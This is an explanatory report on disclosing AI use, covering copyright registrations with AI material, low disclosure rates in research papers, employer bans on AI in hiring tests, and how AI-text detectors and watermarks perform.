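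An applicant who weighed the risks of hiding AI material would therefore use the certificate but stay out of court. The ownership dispute over the game *Melon Sandbox* shows how useful a certificate might be out of court. Ducky, which says it owns the game, alleges that another company used 22 registrations of the game's art to extract settlements and fees from third parties and to have the game removed from app stores. Ducky wants the court to invalidate the registrations.

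Section 506(e) of the Copyright Act makes a knowingly false statement in an application a crime, but the maximum fine is only $2,500. If a court disregards a registration, the copyright in the human part also remains intact, so the owner can submit a new, accurate application.

Before anyone challenges them, owners can also correct the record by filing a supplementary registration that excludes the AI material. The Office keeps the original registration on record with the new one, and a court decides which date applies if there is a lawsuit. Patent law is less forgiving, because nobody can correct a patent on an invention that no person conceived. But the Office doesn't promise that a correction will protect owners if someone challenges the original application, and opponents can use the correction to identify the AI material.

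### Where evidence of AI use supports the claim

Chinese courts give people a reason to show how they used AI. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled on a picture made with Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator. Like the US Office, the court assumed that copyright requires a human author, but it decided that the user was the author because he had selected more than 150 prompts and then modified the result. In 2025 the same court rejected a claim to another AI-made picture because the claimant had kept no records of making it and could offer only a later reconstruction.

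Under this approach, hiding the use of AI would also hide the evidence of authorship. Allen refused to give the US Office his prompts, but in Beijing they would have been his best evidence.

The number of prompts is a poor measure of creativity, because a patient person with no ideas can enter 150 of them, and so can a second AI model. If courts reward long records of prompting, claimants have a reason to produce them. Japan's guidelines list the number of attempts as only one factor, along with the content of the prompts, the user's choice among outputs and any later human changes. This test is harder to game, but its results are also harder to predict. South Korea is closer to the United States and protects only the parts a person changed and creative arrangements of AI output.

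In 2026, India reached a different result on *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, the picture the US Office had refused to register. Thaler had named the AI system DABUS as the author and himself as the owner. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that the registrar of copyrights held that an AI system cannot be an author, but that AI-generated work can meet the law's originality requirement. Under Indian law, the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created". The registrar decided that this was Thaler, who had designed the system and trained it, partly on his own photographs.

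Thaler lost again because he refused to change the name on the application. An applicant who cared more about getting the copyright than about winning the argument could have declared exactly what the machine did, named himself as the author and apparently kept protection for the whole picture. But someone who types one prompt into a commercial image generator has done much less than Thaler, and the decision doesn't settle whether that person or the company that built the generator caused the picture to be created.

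## Why do so few researchers report using AI?

Unlike copyright applicants, who give up part of their claim when they report using AI, researchers lose no legal right by reporting it. Most journals accept AI-assisted papers if the authors disclose the help, and the authors keep full credit. Yet outside computer science, usually fewer than one paper in ten carries a disclosure, though AI use is far more common. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) cites an August 2025 survey in which 84% of 2,430 researchers said they used AI tools in their work.

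### What authors have to report

Publishers mostly agree that an AI cannot be an author and that people must report using one. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) wants authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* adds that they should name the tool and its purpose. Elsevier, one of the largest academic publishers, asks authors to include a separate declaration in the manuscript.

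ICLR requires a statement on AI use for its 2027 meeting, and the statement doesn't count toward the page limit. The submission form also asks for some of the same information. ICLR supplies a template in which authors list the tasks they did and did not use AI for, explain how they checked the results, and take responsibility for the paper.

The rules differ more on which uses authors must disclose. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR told authors to disclose any use of a language model. For its 2025 meeting, NeurIPS did not require authors to declare a model used only for writing, editing or formatting, but asked them to mention it in a separate statistical survey. A researcher who had a chatbot fix the grammar of two papers in 2025, one for each conference, had to disclose this to ICLR but not to NeurIPS.

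Even a single rule can be hard to apply. For abstracts submitted to one of its meetings, the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2025) requires authors to disclose AI used "to produce new text or other material". An author who uses AI to improve a clumsy paragraph could argue either way about whether the result is new text.

### Seventy-six disclosures in 75,000 papers

The most widely quoted evidence that these rules fail comes from a 2026 *PNAS* study by He and Bu. They examined the 5.2 million papers that 5,114 leading journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. He and Bu found that from 2023, AI use rose quickly in journals with and without a policy, with no significant difference in the rate of growth.

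They estimated AI use from adjectives. Language models use some adjectives more often than people do, so AI text changes the mix of adjectives in a batch of abstracts. Suppose an adjective makes up 1 in every 1,000 adjectives in human abstracts and 11 in every 1,000 in a model's. If it makes up 2.7 in every 1,000 in this year's abstracts, that is 17% of the way from 1 to 11, so the model's estimated share is 17%. He and Bu's method does this for all adjectives at once and picks the share that best fits the whole mix. It gives an estimate for a large group of papers and cannot identify any single paper as AI-written. Three other methods, including a commercial AI detector, gave similar trends.

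The result is weaker evidence about the policies than it seems. Of the journals that require disclosure, 96.8% allow authors to use AI for writing and editing, and a rule that permits a tool is unlikely to reduce its use. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some journals they counted as having a policy had none for much of the period.

A fairer test is whether authors disclose. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI for writing, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. Two-thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with an AI policy, about the same as the share of journals that had one. The policies therefore don't seem to have made disclosure much more likely, though 76 papers are too few to be sure.

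He and Bu's best-known figure is a ratio of 40 to 1 for the first quarter of 2025, which they interpret as one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical evidence of AI use. The ratio is an estimated AI share of about 17% divided by the disclosure rate of 0.43%. But the 17% is a share of the pooled text, and it would be the same whether a model had written 17% of the abstracts in full or 17% of every abstract. The ratio of AI-assisted papers to disclosures is 40 to 1 in the first case but about 230 to 1 in the second, because every author used AI.

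The evidence for the disclosure rate, the other half of the ratio, is even weaker. He and Bu had only 4,513 full texts from 2025, so a rate of 0.43% means at most 19 papers. They could download mainly open-access papers, which probably made the disclosure rate look too low.

Cokyasar's study of engineering journals used a random sample of 12,866 articles, including ones behind subscriptions, weighted to represent 1.8 million. No article from before ChatGPT disclosed the use of AI for writing, compared with 1.1% of articles in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. Cokyasar read every document that the search flagged, to exclude papers that only mentioned language models as a subject.

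Elsevier published 79 of the 98 articles with a disclosure. In 2025, 7.0% of its articles had one, compared with 2.2% at the open-access publisher MDPI, 1.4% at Wiley and none at the American Chemical Society. Cokyasar concludes that the disclosure rate largely reflects whether publishers ask for a declaration. The set of articles that He and Bu downloaded would have left out many of Elsevier's subscription articles.

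### Does a direct question help?

In April 2024, BMJ Group, which publishes medical journals, began requiring authors to disclose AI use when they submit a manuscript. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, covers 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals between April and November. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 of them (5.7%), and in 87% of those cases they said they had used it to improve their writing.

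That is more than 50 times He and Bu's rate, which may be because authors are more likely to report AI use when someone asks. The journals of the JAMA Network, another medical publisher, have required authors since 2023 to answer questions about using AI to create or edit a manuscript. But *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, found that authors said yes for only 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts. The rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

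Awesome Capital (2026) reports that a later count put the JAMA Network figure at 3.3% of more than 105,000 manuscripts up to October 2025. That implies a rate of roughly 5% for manuscripts that arrived after May.

The disclosure rate in printed papers from a similar field is not very different. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (Ans, Maggio and colleagues, 2026) found disclosures in 51 of 2,046 articles from the first seven months of 2025, or 2.5%. A direct question may therefore add a few percentage points, but it can't explain most of the gap between 0.1% and 5.7%. He and Bu's early dates and open-access sample probably explain more of it.

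| Source | Papers | Period | Share with a disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 published papers in many fields | 2023 to early 2025 | 0.1% |
| Ans and colleagues | 2,046 articles in medical education | January to July 2025 | 2.5% |
| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 submissions to JAMA Network journals | September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% |
| Cokyasar | Sample of engineering articles | 2025 | 3.7% |
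| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions to BMJ Group journals | April to November 2024 | 5.7% |
| Fourie | 16,300 economics working papers | 2023 to October 2026 | 7.2% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 3,216 papers accepted by EMNLP, a language-technology conference | 2025 | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 19,525 submissions to ICLR | 2026 meeting | 64% |

The computer science figures show that low rates are not inevitable. ICLR told authors to disclose any use and encouraged them to do so in a separate section. EMNLP let them disclose in the text or on a checklist. Computer scientists also build these tools and may be less embarrassed to use them. Because the conferences differ from the medical journals in all these ways, the table can't show which difference matters most.

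Economics has changed fastest. In Fourie's sample, which includes 23 institutional series and the economics section of a large preprint site, the disclosure rate rose from 0.5% in the first half of 2023 to 11% in the first half of 2026, then to 21% between July and October. Most of these papers don't need an editor's acceptance, so their authors have less to fear from disclosure than authors who submit to a journal.

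### Disclosures and detected AI text

A low disclosure rate doesn't show how many authors used AI without disclosing it. The AACR could compare disclosure with detected use because it ran a detector on submissions to its own journals. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, checked 46,500 abstracts from 2021 to 2024. The detector flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT, so false alarms were rare. It flagged 23% of the abstracts from 2024.

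*AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed AI use, although the AACR required them to. In the first half of 2025, the AACR's detector flagged the abstracts of 36% of 7,177 manuscripts, but authors disclosed AI use in only 9% of submissions.

Dividing 9 by 36 gives a compliance rate of 25%, which is probably too high, because the detector did not flag all the authors who disclosed. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a study of *JAMA Network Open*, a detector flagged only 40% of the papers that acknowledged using a language model. If the same were true at the AACR, 3.6% of submissions would be both flagged and disclosed, so only one in ten flagged manuscripts would have come with a disclosure.

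Fourie found something similar in economics, where about one in eight flagged papers discloses AI use. Flags and disclosures appear on the same paper only slightly more often than they would by chance, partly because about four in five disclosures report work on code, data or analysis, which leaves no trace in the prose.

The AACR comparison is the best evidence that many authors break a disclosure rule, because it sets detected AI use against disclosed use in the same manuscripts, under the same rule. But the detector couldn't distinguish abstracts that a model had translated or edited from those it had written from scratch. Some of the flagged authors may have thought their use didn't need reporting.

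### Do co-authors make disclosure less likely?

One person usually fills in the submission form for the whole team, and that person may not know whether the others used AI. A medical paper often has eight or nine authors. If each author might have used AI, the honest answer should be "yes" more often for larger teams.

AlFayyad and colleagues found the opposite at BMJ Group, although the effect was tiny. Each additional author lowered the odds of disclosure by about 1%, so the odds for a team of nine were about 8% lower than for a single author.

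In economics, team size made no clear difference to disclosure. Fourie compared this result with what would happen if each author independently had the same chance of prompting a disclosure. When disclosure is rare, a team of four would then disclose almost four times as often as a single author. The actual increase was far smaller.

Both results suggest that teams don't add up their members' AI use when they write the statement. One person may decide for everyone, or one person may do most of the work with AI. Neither study can distinguish these explanations, and neither supports the idea that co-authors do much to discourage disclosure.

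The economics result is also less certain than one would expect from a sample of 16,300 papers and 1,167 disclosures. Customs vary between series, and two of the 24, the preprint site and the National Bureau of Economic Research, supply more than three-quarters of all the disclosures in Fourie's full collection. Fourie calculates that, for the main comparisons, the differences in disclosure carry about as much information as 3.3 equally informative series would. A change in the instructions to authors at just one of the two large series could look like a pattern in how economists behave.

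### Fear or confusion?

He and Bu suggest several possible reasons why so few researchers report using AI. Authors may not know about the new rules or which uses they cover, and they may worry that editors and reviewers will think less of their work. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) has the second reason in its headline, but He and Bu list it after lack of awareness and tested neither explanation. AlFayyad and colleagues likewise suggest that BMJ authors may be uncertain about the rule or hesitant to declare, without choosing between the two.

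He and Bu call authors' behaviour cautious. Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, objects to any sympathetic account. Glynn replied, "I would describe it as a lie", according to Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest. His criticism is fair to an author who used AI and answered "no" to a clear question, but many of the papers He and Bu counted appeared in journals that did not ask about AI use, so their authors broke no rule.

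Some of the evidence that fear keeps researchers from reporting AI use comes from what they say in private. Staiman, who owns an editing company, has trained more than 30,000 researchers and often asks them why they don't report it. In The Scholarly Kitchen, he gives fear of rejection as the main reason. Several people handle a submission, and one who dislikes AI may be enough to get it rejected. If an editor and three reviewers each had a 10% chance of being that person, the author would have a 34% chance of meeting at least one. Where nobody checks, even a much smaller risk would make silence the better choice.

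Experiments on readers and reviewers generally support the fear of being penalized for admitting AI use, though the penalty for admitting to minor help is small. Evanko and Di Natale found that AACR editors were substantially more likely to reject manuscripts containing AI text before peer review, wherever the authors worked. This may be because weaker papers contain more AI text, but an author who heard about the finding would have reason to be nervous.

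There is some evidence against the idea that authors keep quiet about using AI to avoid rejection. If they did, we might expect the least disclosure at the journals that are hardest to get into, but AlFayyad and colleagues found no link between disclosure and a journal's acceptance rate, impact factor or type of peer review.

Researchers also seem to be careful about what they disclose. In medical education, Ans and colleagues found that disclosures averaged 43 words and mostly mentioned editing and translation. Forty-two of the 51 articles came from countries where English is not the native language, so the researchers had a reason for using AI that most readers would accept. Ans and colleagues call this "safe" disclosure and suspect that it does more to satisfy the rule than to inform anyone.

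Even this safe reason can put authors at a disadvantage. Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that, even in anonymous review, an author who reports using AI for translation may reveal to a reviewer that they are not a native English speaker. They suggest hiding such statements from reviewers until the review is over.

There is also evidence of confusion about the rules. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to disclose AI use for 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 (not needed) to 5 (always needed). The average rating was 4.02 for generating synthetic data and 3.54 for proposing hypotheses, but below 2.5 for editing a paper to make it more readable. Opinions varied widely. People thought disclosure was more necessary when the AI did most of the work and the author checked it loosely than when the author kept close control.

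These answers suggest that many researchers think language editing doesn't count. But editing is the use that authors report most often. It appeared in 96.5% of ICLR's disclosures and 81.4% of EMNLP's, while only 16.1% and 23.3% mentioned code. So some authors do report editing, and they may choose it over other uses because it is harmless to admit.

The belief that editing doesn't count is a poor explanation for why so few authors report AI use to the JAMA Network, because its questions mention editing. An author who had a chatbot polish the text and read the question would know that it counted. But authors may have clicked through without reading, as people often do with forms.

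Honest authors can also struggle to say what the AI did. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), an account of a panel of journal editors, panellist Glickman observed that after many exchanges with a model, authors may find it hard to separate their own reasoning from the AI's help. The panel wanted authors to report the tool, its version, the date, the purpose and the affected content. Someone who has used a chatbot for three months is unlikely to have kept all these details. Staiman says complete reporting can take hours and that authors get nothing in return.

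Glynn wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing", because nobody can say where it ends. This would remove one source of confusion, but nearly everyone would then have to write a statement, and readers would learn little from these statements. ICLR did the opposite for 2027, replacing "any use" with lists of tasks and making it optional to report editing.

Of the four explanations, the lack of a place to report AI use has the clearest support, since Elsevier's disclosure rate is several times that of other engineering publishers. Yet 93% of Elsevier's engineering articles had no disclosure in 2025, and most JAMA and BMJ authors disclosed no AI use when the publisher asked. Some of them had not used AI. For the rest, fear, confusion and the knowledge that journals rarely check probably all matter, but the studies don't show how much each contributes.

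### What evidence would separate them

A journal could find out why so few researchers report using AI by randomly varying its submission form. Half of the authors would see a general question about AI use, and the other half would see a checklist of tasks that included language editing. The journal would also promise a random half of each group that editors and reviewers would not see the answer until they had decided on the paper.

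If the checklist increased disclosure, many authors had been unsure what to report. If the promise increased it, they had been afraid that disclosure would hurt their chances of acceptance. If neither made a difference, the likelier causes would be indifference, ignorance of what co-authors had done, or a fear of readers' reactions that lasts beyond acceptance. A publisher that received as many manuscripts as BMJ Group did in 2024 could detect a rise in disclosure from 5.7% to 8% from either change in a little more than a month.

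The promise would work only if authors believed it. A journal could instead ask again after accepting a paper, when the author no longer had to fear rejection. Authors who changed their answer from "no" to "yes" would probably have been afraid the first time. They would also be admitting that their first answer was false, so the journal would have to promise not to punish them.

Researchers could also measure how many authors knowingly hide AI use without asking anyone to confess. They would give half of a group of recent authors four harmless statements, such as "I submitted this paper close to a deadline", and ask only how many were true. The other half would get the same list plus a fifth statement, that they had used AI on the paper and not disclosed it although the journal asked. If the second group's average were 0.3 higher, about 30% of authors would have concealed their use. Comparing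 this with a detector's results for the same journal would show how many authors who didn't disclose using AI knew they were breaking the rule.

ICLR plans to publish its 2027 submissions and reviews after announcing its decisions on December 9, 2026, which will allow a rougher comparison. Only 1.6% of the disclosures for 2026 mentioned translation, which authors must now report. A large increase would suggest that many had not realised translation counted as AI use. But researchers also used AI more in 2026 than in 2025, so the comparison would be most useful for groups that submitted papers in both years.

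## What happens when employers forbid AI in hiring tests?

An employer uses the answers to a hiring test only to predict how the candidate will do in the job, whereas a journal can publish a sound paper whether or not AI helped to write it. If a model secretly supplied the test answers, better answers make the score more misleading.

In an annual UK survey, 48% of employers were concerned that graduates overstated their skills by using AI during recruitment, according to HRreview's *Over half of employers are worried that student use of AI is 'misrepresenting skills'*. Employers also saw a gap between how candidates performed in selection and what they could do in the job. AI may not be the main cause of this gap, because many of these recruits studied during the pandemic lockdowns and have had little chance to gain work experience.

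Testing people without AI makes less sense for jobs where staff use it all day. US employers reported that 13.3% of their jobs required AI skills and that 10.5% of their entry-level job descriptions mentioned AI, according to Kogod School of Business' *Student Concerns About AI Tempering Their Use of It in Job Search* (2026). Staff in many other jobs probably use AI too. But someone who can't do a task alone will struggle to spot a model's mistakes, so an employer who expects staff to use AI may still want to know what they can do without it.

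### Two kinds of test at one company

Anthropic's February 2025 ban on using AI in job applications covered all of its nearly 150 openings, including those in finance and sales, according to Entrepreneur's *An AI Company With a Popular Writing Tool Tells Candidates They Can't Use It on the Job Application*. The application form said that the company encouraged people to use AI once they had the job. Anthropic changed the rules that July, which Fortune (2025) called backtracking. The company relaxed the ban only where it would have been very hard to enforce, as with help polishing an application. Under the current rules, a candidate may ask Claude for ways to quantify the results of a project they led, but may not have it invent experience.

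One of Anthropic's tests has allowed AI throughout. Tristan Hume, who leads part of the company's work on making its software run faster, designed a take-home test in which engineers speed up code for a simulated chip. More than 1,000 candidates have taken it since early 2024, and dozens now work at the company. Hume explains in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* how Anthropic's own models kept beating the test.

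By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the four-hour limit. Hume rewrote the test to start at the point where Opus 4 began to struggle, and cut the limit to two hours. A few months later, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best two-hour score by any person, which was set by someone who had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

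Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI, but he decided against it, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce. He also thought that since people still did vital work alongside AI at Anthropic, a test should be able to show what they added. His third version uses puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language, so that a model's wide experience of ordinary code helps less. Hume reports that early scores were in line with the quality of candidates' past work, which is encouraging but isn't evidence of how they will do in the job. The puzzles also resemble the job less than the original test did, and stronger models have come out since he described them in January 2026.

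Candidates for this test have no reason to hide their use of AI. But if their best strategy is to let the model do everything, employers learn no more about them from their scores than from scores on a test where everyone ignores an AI ban.

### How many candidates use AI anyway?

The longest-running figures come from the Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a UK membership body that surveys its members. University of Derby researchers analysed the 2025 data in *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (Lai and Hooley, 2025). The share of employers that suspected or confirmed misconduct in their selection process rose from 78% in 2024 to 85% in 2025 and 92% in 2026 (ISE, 2026). The most common forms in 2026 were unauthorised use of AI in interviews and in online assessments.

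These percentages count employers, so they are weak evidence of how many candidates break the rules. If one candidate in ten did so and employers noticed every case, an employer that tested 24 people would have a 92% chance of finding at least one rule-breaker. An employer that tested 250 people would have the same chance if only one in a hundred broke the rules. The percentages also include employers whose suspicions may have been wrong.

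Prospects Luminate reports that one in ten students in a 2025 survey had used AI to complete online tests or during interviews. Prospects is a careers service run by Jisc, a UK education non-profit, and doesn't depend on selling tests. The figure could be too low, since people are reluctant to admit cheating. Some of these students may also have broken no rule. In the same year, 45% of employers had given applicants no guidance on when they could use AI, according to ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025).

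AI use is more common in the job search as a whole than in hiring tests. In a 2025 survey of US students that the job site Indeed sponsored, a third of graduating seniors said they had used AI to look for work, most often for cover letters. Many employers allow that.

University assessments are a rough comparison for hiring tests. *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 6,000 students at UK universities. Of those who used AI in their studies, 67% said they would not use it on an assessment if told not to. The other third includes anyone who was unsure, but the result suggests that a ban without checks would not stop everyone. Job applicants also risk less than students, who could lose a degree.

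Companies that sell tests or hiring software have reasons to understate or overstate how many candidates cheat with AI. In an article on ace.media, the assessment company Clevry argues that fear of AI cheating is out of proportion and that few candidates do it. Clevry would lose business if employers stopped trusting assessments, while a company that sells cheating detection benefits if employers think cheating is common.

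Candidates also use AI covertly in live interviews, and some companies sell software for this. In 2025, 61% of the employers in the ISE survey said they had encountered undisclosed or unauthorised AI use in interviews, more than reported any other form of misconduct. A Manchester recruiter quoted in Tech Times UK's *It's Like an Autocue* (2026) listed the signs as delays, filler phrases and unnatural language. Nervous candidates and people interviewing in a second language show these too.

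### Two candidates, one ban

Suppose Ana and Ben apply for the same job, and each would score 60 on a take-home test without help. Using AI would raise either score to 85. The employer forbids AI, catches and disqualifies one rule-breaker in ten, and hires the remaining applicant with the highest score.

If Ana and Ben both obey the ban, each has a 50% chance of the job. If Ana obeys and Ben doesn't, Ben gets it 90% of the time, though he is no better at the work. Ana would have to be 25 points better than Ben to have an equal chance. If she breaks the rule too, her chance rises from 10% to 49.5%. When Ana obeys, Ben does better by cheating unless the employer catches at least half of the people who cheat.

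The break-even formula gives an even higher threshold under a ban, because it starts with someone who has already used AI and can only confess or keep quiet. Ben can still do the test honestly. A weak candidate would probably fail that way, and so loses almost nothing if caught using AI. A strong candidate who expects to pass has more to lose, so the threat of disqualification works best on the people who least need AI.

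Suppose 100 people apply, and 20 of them can pass without AI. With AI, three-quarters of the other 80 would pass too. The employer bans AI but doesn't check, and 30 people use it anyway, 6 of whom could have passed without it. All 20 who can pass without AI do pass, along with 18 of the 24 others who used it. Rule-breakers make up 30% of the applicants and 63% of those who pass (24 of 38).

If the employer then interviews all 38 under supervision, it can still find the 20 it wants. The ban has helped, because 80 people would have passed the same test with AI allowed. But if the employer instead fills ten jobs by score, and the answers written with AI score highest, all ten go to people who broke the rule, and on average only two or three of them are able. Allowing everyone to use AI would also give the employer two or three able people in ten, without shutting out the honest candidates.

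The numbers above are invented, but many employers have this policy. In 2025, 29% of employers in the ISE survey advised candidates not to use AI but took no action if they did.

### When anyone can send a tailored letter

Galdin and Silbert's study of Freelancer.com shows in more detail how hiring changes when employers can't tell who used AI. It uses the platform's data on 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, which employers posted between January 2021 and July 2024 with budgets of $30 to $250. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin explains that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable to them.

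Galdin and Silbert had a language model grade letters from 0 to 18. Most of the grade depended on tailoring, including evidence that the worker had read the job post and understood the task. A letter almost identical to one the worker had sent elsewhere got no credit for tailoring. In a small sample, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

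Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of about a minute and a half on each application. When the same worker spent longer, the letter was usually better tailored. Workers who spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Economists, following Michael Spence's 1973 work, call such a letter a signal. Employers could learn from it because good workers found it easier to produce than weak ones did.

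In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave paying members a tool that wrote a cover letter with one click. Letters written with it had an average grade of 11.9, compared with 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT. Among the letters written with the tool, those that took longer had lower grades. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, but workers who didn't mention it weren't breaking a rule, because the platform itself offered it.

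Employers soon put less weight on the letters. A well-tailored letter had helped a worker as much as cutting their price by about $26, but by spring 2024 it helped only as much as a cut of about $15. Workers who still wrote their own letters also lost part of their advantage.

In Galdin and Silbert's simulated market without letters, able workers lost jobs to weaker ones. The simulation used estimates of workers' ability and their costs of doing the work, based on their bids and effort before ChatGPT. Abler workers tended to have higher costs, so they won fewer jobs once price mattered more. Ratings and other visible facts about the workers were a poor substitute for letters because they explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

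Average pay fell by 5% in the simulation, but employers as a group gained less than 1%, because lower pay made up for hiring weaker workers. Employers of this kind therefore have little reason to spend money on catching AI letters. The result may not apply to permanent jobs, where a bad hire can cost far more than $250.

Real employers in 2024 still gave letters some weight, so the simulation probably exaggerates what had happened by then. The data also end in July 2024, and workers have had better models since.

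Two newer field experiments suggest that a cover letter written with AI may not help the applicant much. *Labor market signals*, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in February 2026, found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in the standard parts of the letter, which influence recruiters less. In a working-paper version, Abbas Nejad and colleagues add that the models removed grammatical errors but made letters harder to read by using longer words.

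If that is generally true, applicants gain little by hiding AI use in a letter, and employers lose little by allowing it. A take-home test is different because a model can write the entire answer that the employer scores.

### What employers have changed

The most common change is that employers now tell candidates the rules. In the ISE surveys, the share of employers giving guidance on AI rose from 55% in 2025 to 82% in 2026. Guidance removes the excuse of not knowing, and it should help candidates who were avoiding uses the employer would have allowed, but it doesn't change Ben's calculation.

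Many employers have relaxed the rules for early stages. In 2025, 46% of employers had no problem with candidates using AI at some point in the process. Among those that permitted it, 61% allowed it for CVs and cover letters and 41% for application form questions. Like Anthropic, these employers have mostly stopped forbidding AI in the parts of the process where it is hardest to detect.

In 2025, a third of employers said generative AI was leading them to redesign their selection process, up from 23% the year before, and another 46% were reviewing theirs. But 30% had no way to detect or deal with misconduct. The most common measures were guidelines on cheating (33%) and time limits on assessments (29%).

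Time limits may now do more harm than good. They made sense when a candidate had to copy each question into a chatbot and wait. In Hume's test, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, while people typically spent half of their two hours understanding the problem. People kept their advantage over the model only when they had unlimited time. A short test can therefore increase the advantage that candidates who break a ban have over those who obey it.

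Adding a round with a human interviewer is more direct. In a survey by Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, more than half of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries said they had done this, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026). Many were worried about fake applicants as well as real ones with hidden help. If the extra interview is by video, candidates can still get the covert help that employers report, so its value depends on whether the interviewer can control what the candidate sees.

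Other employers rely on their own judgment of who has used AI. About 74% of hiring managers said they could spot it in an application, and more than half said they were much less likely to hire an applicant who had used it, according to 2024 figures from the company CV Genius that Fortune reported. But managers can be wrong, and their mistakes hurt honest applicants. *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) reports a survey in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they had mistaken for AI. The 90% would include any recruiter who did this even once, so the number of candidates affected could be small or very large.

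Interviewing everyone in person would avoid much of this, but UK employers received an average of 141 applications for each graduate job in 2026. An hour with each applicant would take one interviewer almost four working weeks per job. Employers therefore use cheap screening tests that candidates take alone. In 2025, 57% of employers' numerical reasoning tests ran without human involvement, while people ran almost all in-person interviews and group exercises.

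*Students use AI to compete, yet oppose AI assessment* (Rea, 2026) describes a Prospects survey of 5,000 students and graduates. Many of them used AI to improve their chances but worried that employers' use of it would hurt them. In the 2025 ISE survey, 70% of employers expected to automate more of their selection over the next five years.

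## Can a finished work show whether AI made it?

Employers who reject applications that read like AI are relying on people's limited ability to recognise AI writing. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers at a US master's programme in public policy to rate how likely it was that AI had written each of 100 essays. When a commercial AI detector had classified one essay in a pair as AI-written and the other as human-written, the officers gave the AI essay the more suspicious rating about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

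The best detection software now recognises nearly all text that a model wrote from start to finish, and it rarely flags text that a person wrote alone. It is much less reliable when a person and a model both worked on the text, and it can't show who had the idea.

### Detectors and watermarks

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word, so its text is usually easier for another model to predict than human text. The simplest detectors measure this predictability and flag text that scores high. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) distinguishes these detectors from newer methods that compare a text's predictability under two models, and from classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI text.

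Pangram and GPTZero, two commercial detectors that researchers often test, are classifiers. Pangram's developers train it on human texts paired with closely matching AI texts, so that it learns differences in style rather than subject. It splits a long document into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI text, and reports the share of windows above a threshold. A document can score 100% even if a person wrote some of it, because each window needs only enough AI text to trigger a flag.

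A plagiarism checker can show the accused person the passage they copied. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that an AI detector offers no such evidence, only a verdict and a score.

A watermark is a hidden mark added to a work to identify where it came from. An AI company can, for example, have its model choose between equally good words according to a secret pattern, and anyone who knows the pattern can test for it. The tester doesn't have to judge style and can calculate in advance how often human text would match by chance. But the test detects only text from models whose makers add the mark, and rewriting the text can weaken or remove it.

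### How accurate are the best detectors?

Four recent studies tested Pangram and GPTZero on text that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, so flagging any of that text as AI-written was an error. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 passages from reviews, blogs, news, novels and CVs, and had four models write a counterpart to each. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) had models write new peer reviews and polish human ones. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) did much the same with research abstracts. Isley and colleagues ran both detectors on essays by people who applied to a master's programme before ChatGPT was available.

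In each cell below, the first figure is for Pangram and the second for GPTZero.

| Test | AI-written text flagged | Human text flagged after AI polishing | Human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, everyday writing | 97–99% / 97–99.8% | Not tested | 0% / 0.7% |
| Saha and colleagues, peer reviews | 98% / 96% | 3.1% / 3.4% | 0% / 1% |
| Karr and colleagues, abstracts from 2013–15 | 97% / 84% | 64% / 38% | 0% / 0% |
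| Isley and colleagues, admissions essays | Unknown | Not tested | 0.3% / 0.8% of applicants |

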